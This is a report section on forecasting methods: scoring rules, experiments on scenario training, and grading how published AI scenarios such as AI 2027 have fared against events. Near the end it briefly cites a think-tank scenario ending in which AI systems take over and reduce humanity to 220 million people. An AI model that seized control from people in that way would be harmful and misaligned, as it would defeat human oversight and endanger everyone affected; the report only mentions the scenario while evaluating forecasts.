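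Suppose the group starts again and gives the income a 60% chance of surviving to 2055 and a 40% chance of ending. A facilitator then divides the ending into four cases by main cause, so that only one can happen, and asks about each separately.

| Outcome by 2055 | Asked as two outcomes | Asked case by case | Divided by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income survives | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Ends because tax revenue falls | | 30% | 20% |
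| Ends because voters turn against it | | 30% | 20% |
| Ends because the state breaks up | | 15% | 10% |
| Ends for another reason | | 15% | 10% |
| **All endings** | **40%** | **90%** | **60%** |
| **Total** | **100%** | **150%** | **100%** |

Dividing every figure by 1.5 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance that the income ends has risen from 40% to 60%, even though the group has learned no new facts. If the facilitator had divided survival into four cases instead, the same procedure could have made survival look more likely. A futures wheel or a premortem can have this effect if it lists many ways for one outcome to happen and few for the alternative.

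*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* found that professionals' probabilities also depended on whether a possibility was presented whole or in parts. Training in the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique meant to keep analysts from settling on one explanation too early, did not make them more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaging across analysts reduced the mean absolute error by 61%. This figure covers both steps, so it doesn't show how much the adjustment alone helped.

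### How to score a forecast

Checking that probabilities add up doesn't show which kind of forecast is more accurate, since 40% and 60% are both coherent answers to the question about the citizens' income. To find that out, researchers need to compare many forecasts with known outcomes, using a scoring rule.

The usual scoring rule is the *Brier score*. The scorer takes the forecast probability of each possible outcome, subtracts 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens, and 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5 on each.

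Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. A person who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect an average score of 0.42 by saying 70%, but 0.6 by rounding up to 100%.

### Experts on Canada and Japan

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political experts' forecasts from the late 1980s, tested scenario exercises on some of those experts. In one exercise they imagined how Canada might break up, and in another they imagined possible futures for the Japanese economy. Tetlock reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment*, which Bryan Caplan summarised on Econlib.

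Before the exercises, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, they judged every outcome more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had followed increasingly specific paths, such as one in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. Tetlock argues that people who focus on such vivid images find it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

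The exercises also led the experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate. Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are usually better forecasters. In these exercises, the foxes who specialised in the country concerned did worst. They knew enough to fill in each path with believable detail and were open-minded enough to take it seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed whatever did not fit their theory.

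This is the most direct evidence that imagining more futures can make forecasts less accurate, but it comes from only two topics. In both, the experts raised their probabilities for changes that never happened. A method that makes every upheaval seem more likely will look less accurate in a period with few upheavals than in a turbulent one.

The Brier score shows how turbulent the period would have to be. Suppose an exercise leads an expert to raise the chance of each of many upheavals from 10% to 30%. For each one that happens, her score improves from 1.62 to 0.98. For each one that doesn't, it worsens from 0.02 to 0.18. The improvement is four times as large as the loss, so the exercise makes her more accurate if more than one in five of the upheavals happen. Few countries break up, so the exercise would probably make an expert on Canada less accurate. Nobody knows what share of the possible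 upheavals will happen to the institutions in the 2045 example.

### Forty-five minutes of training

A much larger experiment had a more favourable result. From 2011, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the winning team randomly assigned its volunteers to different kinds of training and ways of working.

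In the first year, 1,593 people were split among nine conditions. A third of the conditions had no training, a third had scenario training and a third had probability training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes the contents of the scenario course:

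1. Make sure that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up correctly.
2. Explore and challenge assumptions.
3. Identify the main causes that could drive events.
4. Consider the best and worst cases, and set a range that should contain the result 95% of the time.
5. Avoid correcting too far.

Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed, and some discussed the questions in teams. The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

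| How people worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
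| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Overall, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, and those with probability training were more accurate still. Both differences were statistically reliable, though the benefit of scenario training was small. On a yes-or-no question, giving the correct answer a 53% chance produces a score of 0.44, and giving it a 55% chance produces 0.41. Scenario training helped most in the first week, when people knew least. It made no difference in the middle weeks, whether people worked alone or in teams. In the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams, and by then being on a team mattered more than either kind of training.

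The second year of the experiment kept probability training but dropped scenario training, so the evidence for scenario training covers only one year. Kokotajlo reports that the researchers later merged the two into one course. When trained forecasters noted which of the merged course's principles they had used, only comparing the question with similar past events was reliably associated with better forecasts. This correlation can't prove that the comparison improved the forecasts, but it suggests that the imaginative parts of the course may have contributed little.

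### Why the two results do not conflict

The tournament's scenario course began with the rule that Tetlock's experts broke, which is that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%. It also warned people against overpredicting change. The volunteers therefore learned to explore alternatives without overestimating how likely they were, whereas the experts on Canada explored alternatives without an effective safeguard. Together, these results support teaching people to check that their probabilities add up correctly after any exercise that produces many scenarios. They can't show whether exploring alternatives helped the volunteers, because no volunteers received the exploration and the safeguards separately.

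The course also didn't test the methods in this report. Dator's transformation future, a wild card and a weirdtopia all encourage people to imagine change, while the tournament's course held them back from doing so. The tournament's questions were close to the present and stayed open for 102 days on average. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, which people could answer without imagining a very different society.

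Another question shows how a cautious approach can reduce accuracy. In September 2011, forecasters estimated the chance of a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Mellers and colleagues treat the clash as an event that could easily have gone the other way, and one surprise is no reason to abandon base rates. But if such surprises became common, people who relied on past rates would keep underestimating them until those rates reflected the change.

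### Forecasts over decades

Forecasting skill declines as the horizon lengthens. According to Scoblic and Tetlock, even the best forecasters come close to random guessing on events three to five years away, which would seem to rule out useful forecasts for 2045.

Some subjects are easier to forecast because they rarely change. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored judgments that people made about such subjects in 1988 and 1997, including national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. The judgments covered the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Someone who knows only how rarely these things change can make a reasonable forecast, but it is harder to know which countries will be the exceptions.

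Specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to borders. On subjects where specialists had shown no advantage in shorter-range forecasts, accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened. This suggests that a rough way to judge whether to trust a long-range forecast is to check whether specialists beat generalists at five-year forecasts on the same subject.

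When forecasts concern rare events, a single event can change how a whole group of forecasters is judged, even after 25 years of results. Tetlock and colleagues considered how the comparison would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated it.

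The study did not test whether imagining scenarios helps, but it is somewhat relevant to the 2045 example. Borders and human lifespans have long records, so a forecaster can begin with past rates of change, but there is no record of what happens to firms after AI takes over office work. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, similarly suggested in 2019 that comparisons with the past might be less useful for some questions about advanced AI than they are in geopolitics.

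Forecasts about AI have changed quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that the median AI researcher surveyed in 2022 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2060. In a survey a year later, the median was 2047. Researchers in 2023 were also asked about the full automation of labour, and their median answer was 2116. The two questions are not identical, but the 69-year gap is hard to explain by the definitions alone. It resembles the way other people's probabilities shift when someone describes an outcome differently.

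### Joining scenarios to early indicators

Scoblic and Tetlock propose using each method for what it does better. Scenario writers describe several distant futures, and forecasters estimate the chances of nearer events that would indicate which one is approaching. Each forecasting question must pass the *clairvoyance test*, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

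Their example uses four scenarios for China in 2050, from triumph to implosion. For "Triumphant China", they suggest asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network would have more African viewers than Voice of America. China did not take the island, and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023. These answers count only slightly against the scenario, because neither event was likely even if the scenario was coming true.

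The same problem could arise with the 2045 example. Suppose a group gives that world a 25% chance and considers two questions for 2030.

| Question for 2030 | Chance of "yes" if the 2045 example is coming | Chance of "yes" otherwise | After "yes", 25% becomes | After "no", 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a G7 country paid every adult a full income for a year? | 15% | 5% | 50% | 23% |
| Have five G20 countries adopted one definition of taxable AI profits? | 70% | 20% | 54% | 11% |

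The question about tax definitions is more useful than the income question, though it sounds less important, because either answer would change the group's estimate considerably. The income question has only a 7.5% chance of a "yes", and a "no" would barely change the estimate. Forecasters call this a question's *value of information*, the average amount of uncertainty that its answer removes. By the standard formula, the tax question's value of information is almost nine times the income question's.

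In 2026, RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus published a fuller procedure, called integrated strategic forecasting.

1. Agree on the issue, the period and who will use the results.
2. Write scenarios in the usual way, then break each one into the forces behind it and the signals that would show those forces at work. Turn the signals into questions with definite answers, and keep the ones with the most value of information.
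3. Arrange the questions on a map that links them to the signals and forces.
4. Ask a crowd of forecasters for probabilities, and use their figures and reasons to revise the scenarios.
5. Brief the decision-makers when questions are settled, and repeat the process in time for the next round of planning.

RAND and Metaculus illustrate the procedure with a map for the question of how AI will change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop products. The map organises questions but does not show that the procedure improves forecasts. The idea has a precedent in Foretell, a pilot that used crowd forecasts of near-term events to inform larger scenarios about technology and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the pilot in *Future Indices*.

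Choosing informative questions is hard. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 293 questions from a prediction market, whose prices serve as probabilities. For each question, a model proposed a smaller one that should have an answer within a particular 30-day period. For a question about an American recession, for example, it might ask whether investment in AI data centres will stop growing. The study then measured how far the original question's market price moved between the day before the smaller question was answered and the day after.

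More capable models proposed better questions, which helped other forecasters on average. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments, and weaker models did not reliably beat it. Newer models may do better. The measure also misses some good questions, because traders who anticipate an answer may move the price days earlier. And 30 days is short compared with the decades that most scenarios about advanced AI cover.

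Sarma and colleagues recommend similar indicators for AI policy. They suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if AI systems have "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. Forecasters can't use the second indicator until someone defines "substantially", because even a clairvoyant would have to ask what it means. Sarma and colleagues also want more conditional questions, such as how the timing of AGI would change under a different investment policy. Conditional forecasts are more useful to a minister than a date alone, but they are harder to score because only one of the policies will happen.

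Question clusters should limit both errors described at the start of this section. Forecasters judge one plain event at a time instead of a whole story, and scored questions leave little room for people to see what they expected. But no published experiment appears to have compared groups that used clusters with groups that forecast the same events without scenarios. Such an experiment could begin with questions that close within a year, so that both groups could be scored before anyone relied on the method for forecasts about 2045.

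The questions also come from the scenarios, so a future that nobody imagined will have no indicators of its own. If the 2045 example and its three alternatives all imply that office employment will fall by 2032, and it rises instead, comparing the four will only show which fits least badly, and the group will need a new scenario more than another forecast.

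## How published AI scenarios have fared, and how they were made

Some AI scenarios describe years that have now arrived, so people have begun to compare them with what happened. The two best-known scenarios were written forward from the present, one year at a time. Neither used backcasting, Dator's four futures or any other standard foresight method.

### One year at a time

Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, objected that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future. Kokotajlo's own procedure was simple:

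1. Write a detailed account of next year, as realistic as possible.
2. Treat that account as fact and write the following year.
3. Repeat. If a step seems implausible, keep it only if nothing more plausible comes to mind.

This reverses backcasting, and the two can give different results. Suppose a writer begins the 2045 example in 2027, when 20 million of the country's 50 million adults do office work. Employers dismiss nobody, but AI replaces the 10% of office staff who leave each year. After seven years, fewer than half of the office jobs remain (20 million × 0.9⁷, or about 9.6 million). In the backcast, office workers could press for a citizens' income by striking while they still had jobs. In this version, the people who lose out are mostly school-leavers whom nobody hires. They can't strike, and the remaining office workers may see no reason to strike for them.

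However, writing a scenario forward year by year lends itself to familiarity bias. The writer keeps the previous year's firms, money and parliament, and removes one only if something in that year would plausibly end it. The scenario can easily reach 2045 with all of them still in place.

### What the 2021 essay got right

Kokotajlo published the essay more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2025 a reader graded 35 of its claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition.

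| Grade | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | **19** |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | **9** |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | **7** |
| **All claims** | **9** | **10** | **16** | **35** |

The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. With 2 points for a correct claim and 1 for an ambiguous one, the essay's claims averaged 1.34. Isaac Asimov's predictions averaged 0.82 on the same scale in an earlier report, but he was looking 36 years ahead on average. Some of the essay's claims were too vague to test properly, such as one that hype about AI was building in 2022.

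Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had expected developers to move from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves, and then to "bureaucracies" of AI systems that call on one another and check one another's work. Developers did roughly this. He also correctly predicted that AI assistants would arrive in 2026, but he underestimated how many people would regularly talk to chatbots by then, putting the number in the hundreds of millions.

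Kokotajlo wrongly expected developers to build these assistants by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Developers trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead. The essay also predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. Some events came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and that AI beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025.

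Kokotajlo's boldest claim about society was wrong. He predicted that widespread AI propaganda and censorship would drive ideological groups onto separate versions of the internet by 2026. Platforms such as Truth Social and Bluesky do attract different political groups, but this split is much smaller than he predicted, and AI did not cause it. Kokotajlo is still unsure how much propaganda AI produces, because the people who run bot networks don't publish figures.

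Kokotajlo told Collier that he didn't think to ask how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings until he was writing that part of the scenario. This is one author's recollection, but it suggests that writing a scenario forward in time can change its content as well as its dates.

### AI 2027, too fast and then too slow

AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company uses AI to speed up its own research, and during 2027 its AI systems go from automating all coding to superintelligence. Kokotajlo says the method was much the same as in 2021. AI 2027 also drew on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, according to a summary that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

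Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the first year of their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. The table shows some of their results and a later revenue figure from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 (72% at the start) | 85% | 74.5% |
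| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, and concluded that quantitative progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. They judged most of the descriptive claims to be on schedule, although some were already true at publication.

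They got 65% by averaging within each category first, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. One result depends on whether the prediction is taken from their model or from the graph they published, which contained an error. The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace the model implied, but at 0.66 times the pace on the graph.

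They write a detailed path, later measure how fast events are following it, and use the result to adjust their forecast dates for the remaining events. This works only while events stay on roughly the same path. If companies had given up on automating research, for example, adjusting the dates would not have made the scenario accurate.

In February 2026, the correction moved the scenario's rise to superintelligence from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By July, progress was at about 75% of the scenario's pace, according to preliminary figures.

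The largest change came in November. METR, which measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. All of these forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

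Events seemed to be moving at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace in February, but in November they were five months ahead of the scenario on one important measure. METR's estimate is uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A figure near the bottom of that range would probably remove the five-month lead.

### Morphological analysis

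A year-by-year scenario follows one path. *Morphological analysis* starts from all the combinations of a few uncertainties and removes those that make no sense.

The five assumptions in the 2045 example give 32 worlds. A group might first rule out the 8 where the state has gone but people still vote for its government, which leaves 24. If it also decides that money can't survive without a state, it removes another 4. The first decision is close to a matter of logic, but the second is a guess about society, and people have used gold and silver where no state guaranteed them. Although the method looks exhaustive, familiarity bias can return whenever a group removes a world as implausible.

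Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, used the technique for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They published five scenarios in July 2025, each with two endings. In its account of the method, the Centre for Future Generations describes these steps:

1. The team listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI.
2. It kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, such as whether AI at least triples the speed of AI research, and treated each as a yes-or-no question. Nine such questions have 512 combinations of answers.
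3. It discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.
4. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines, then revised them over several months with help from 20 outside experts.

In the third step, the team ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China unless AI was already speeding up research, which alone removed 128 of the 512 combinations. The team also left out worlds with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more to policymakers. The final set therefore shows what the team thought officials should prepare for, rather than the range of likely futures.

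The team's original 25 factors included job losses, public backlash and the belief that AI is conscious, but the team set these aside as causes or effects of the others. Unemployment appears in the finished stories, but the team never varied it separately in the grid. Adding more questions to the grid would help, but it would also multiply the possible combinations. *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk* proposes a grid with 13 dimensions and 43 conditions, which allows up to about five million combinations.

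The UK Government Office for Science had used the same technique in 2023, with five uncertainties. One was access, meaning how widely available AI systems are. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) gives access a score of either 1 or 5 out of 5 in every scenario. By 2026 the office expected a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI while slightly weaker models became widely available, and a single access score can't describe both.

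### Checking dated claims

Few claims in these two sets are both due and specific enough to check.

| Scenario | Claim | Evidence so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau (Centre for Future Generations) | Progress flattens further by late 2026 | The best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 | Wrong |
| Plateau | By mid-2026, training the largest public models takes well over 10²⁷ operations | Companies rarely publish the figure | Precise, but nobody outside can score it |
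| Take-off (same set) | AI scores 1.21 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, by the end of 2025 | 1.13, on five of the seven tasks | Close |
| Take-off | AI agents triple the pace of research at two companies during 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic was about double in November 2026 | Not yet due |
| AI Disappoints (UK, 2023) | AI improves more slowly than many expected by 2030 | Software tasks that AI completes about half the time grew from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 | Not yet due, but far off course |

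The five scenarios contradict one another, so most of them have to be wrong, and the failure of Plateau does not mean that the whole set failed. A set succeeds if events fall within its range, and here they have stayed near the fast end. But it would be hard for events to fall outside a range that runs from stagnation to superintelligence. Özcan and colleagues also gave no probabilities, so a reader in 2025 could not have learned from the set which end to prepare for.

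Many other claims are too vague to score. In Plateau, accountants "rely daily" on AI agents by late 2025, but the scenario doesn't give the share who do. A claim that half of accounting firms with more than 50 staff would use an AI agent every working day by December 2025 would have passed the clairvoyance test. In AI Disappoints, investors are disappointed and uptake is "mixed", which could describe almost any technology in almost any year. The UK scenarios also come with a warning that the real future will probably contain elements of all five. This is sensible advice for planners, but it means hardly any outcome could count against the set.

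### Forecasters who wrote no scenario

A scenario's accuracy is hard to judge without a comparison. One comparison is a set of forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people who answered separate questions and did not have to write a story. Epoch AI reviewed these forecasts with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
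| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most tests of ability and worse on revenue and public opinion. AI 2027 similarly overestimated SWE-bench results but came much closer on revenue. It was published several months into 2025, while the survey gave its participants a revenue figure that partly dated from August 2024, so the difference on revenue may have had nothing to do with writing a story.

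The survey also found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted the year's test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Since a year of scores did not distinguish between such different views of the next decade, it is unlikely to show which of two ways of writing scenarios is more accurate.

Todd reviewed a longer period, 18 months of forecasts, and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann proof found with Anthropic's Claude came less than two years later, in November 2026. Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period, with events moving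 at 70–90% of its pace.

### Why this record cannot rank the methods

AI 2027 and *What 2026 looks like* (2021) have done well, but they share a lead author, Kokotajlo, so they are closer to one success than two. People also noticed the 2021 essay partly because it succeeded. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop on such stories, and a fair test would grade every story from that workshop. The essay includes a challenge to critics to produce their own scenario from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair reply to a critic, but people whose scenarios failed have little reason to come forward.

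Kokotajlo also knew the technology well. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step was for existing systems, and that he was partly lucky with the exact years. Someone with the same knowledge might have done as well with a futures wheel. To separate the method's effect from the writer's, researchers would have to assign methods at random, as the forecasting tournament did with its training courses.

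The scenario sets are not independent of one another either. The Centre for Future Generations used the 2021 essay as a model, consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, and took its upper limits on computing power largely from AI 2027. Its near miss on RE-Bench came from the median Metaculus forecast of 1.21 and owed little to morphological analysis.

The record also covers only one to five years, mostly in the extended present, when firms, states and money were very likely to survive whatever happened with AI. An author with severe familiarity bias could have scored well on every measure in these tables. The claims that would test for this bias are about much later years. In one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, most countries pay a universal basic income by 2032 and a global government is emerging. In the other, AI systems take over, and by 2196 only 220 million people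 are left. Such claims are the hardest to score because they are distant and often vague.

Nobody appears to have published a score for an AI scenario made with backcasting, a premortem, Dator's four futures, causal layered analysis, a futures wheel or a weirdtopia. The closest cases are the Hawaii forecast about robots' rights, which is still unresolved, and *The Age of Em*, whose assumption about AI has failed. The Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 scenarios in 2026 and explained what had changed, but the new report's description of its method doesn't mention scoring the old scenarios. EY's four futures and both UK sets describe 2030, so there is still time to write down which observations would count for or against each scenario.
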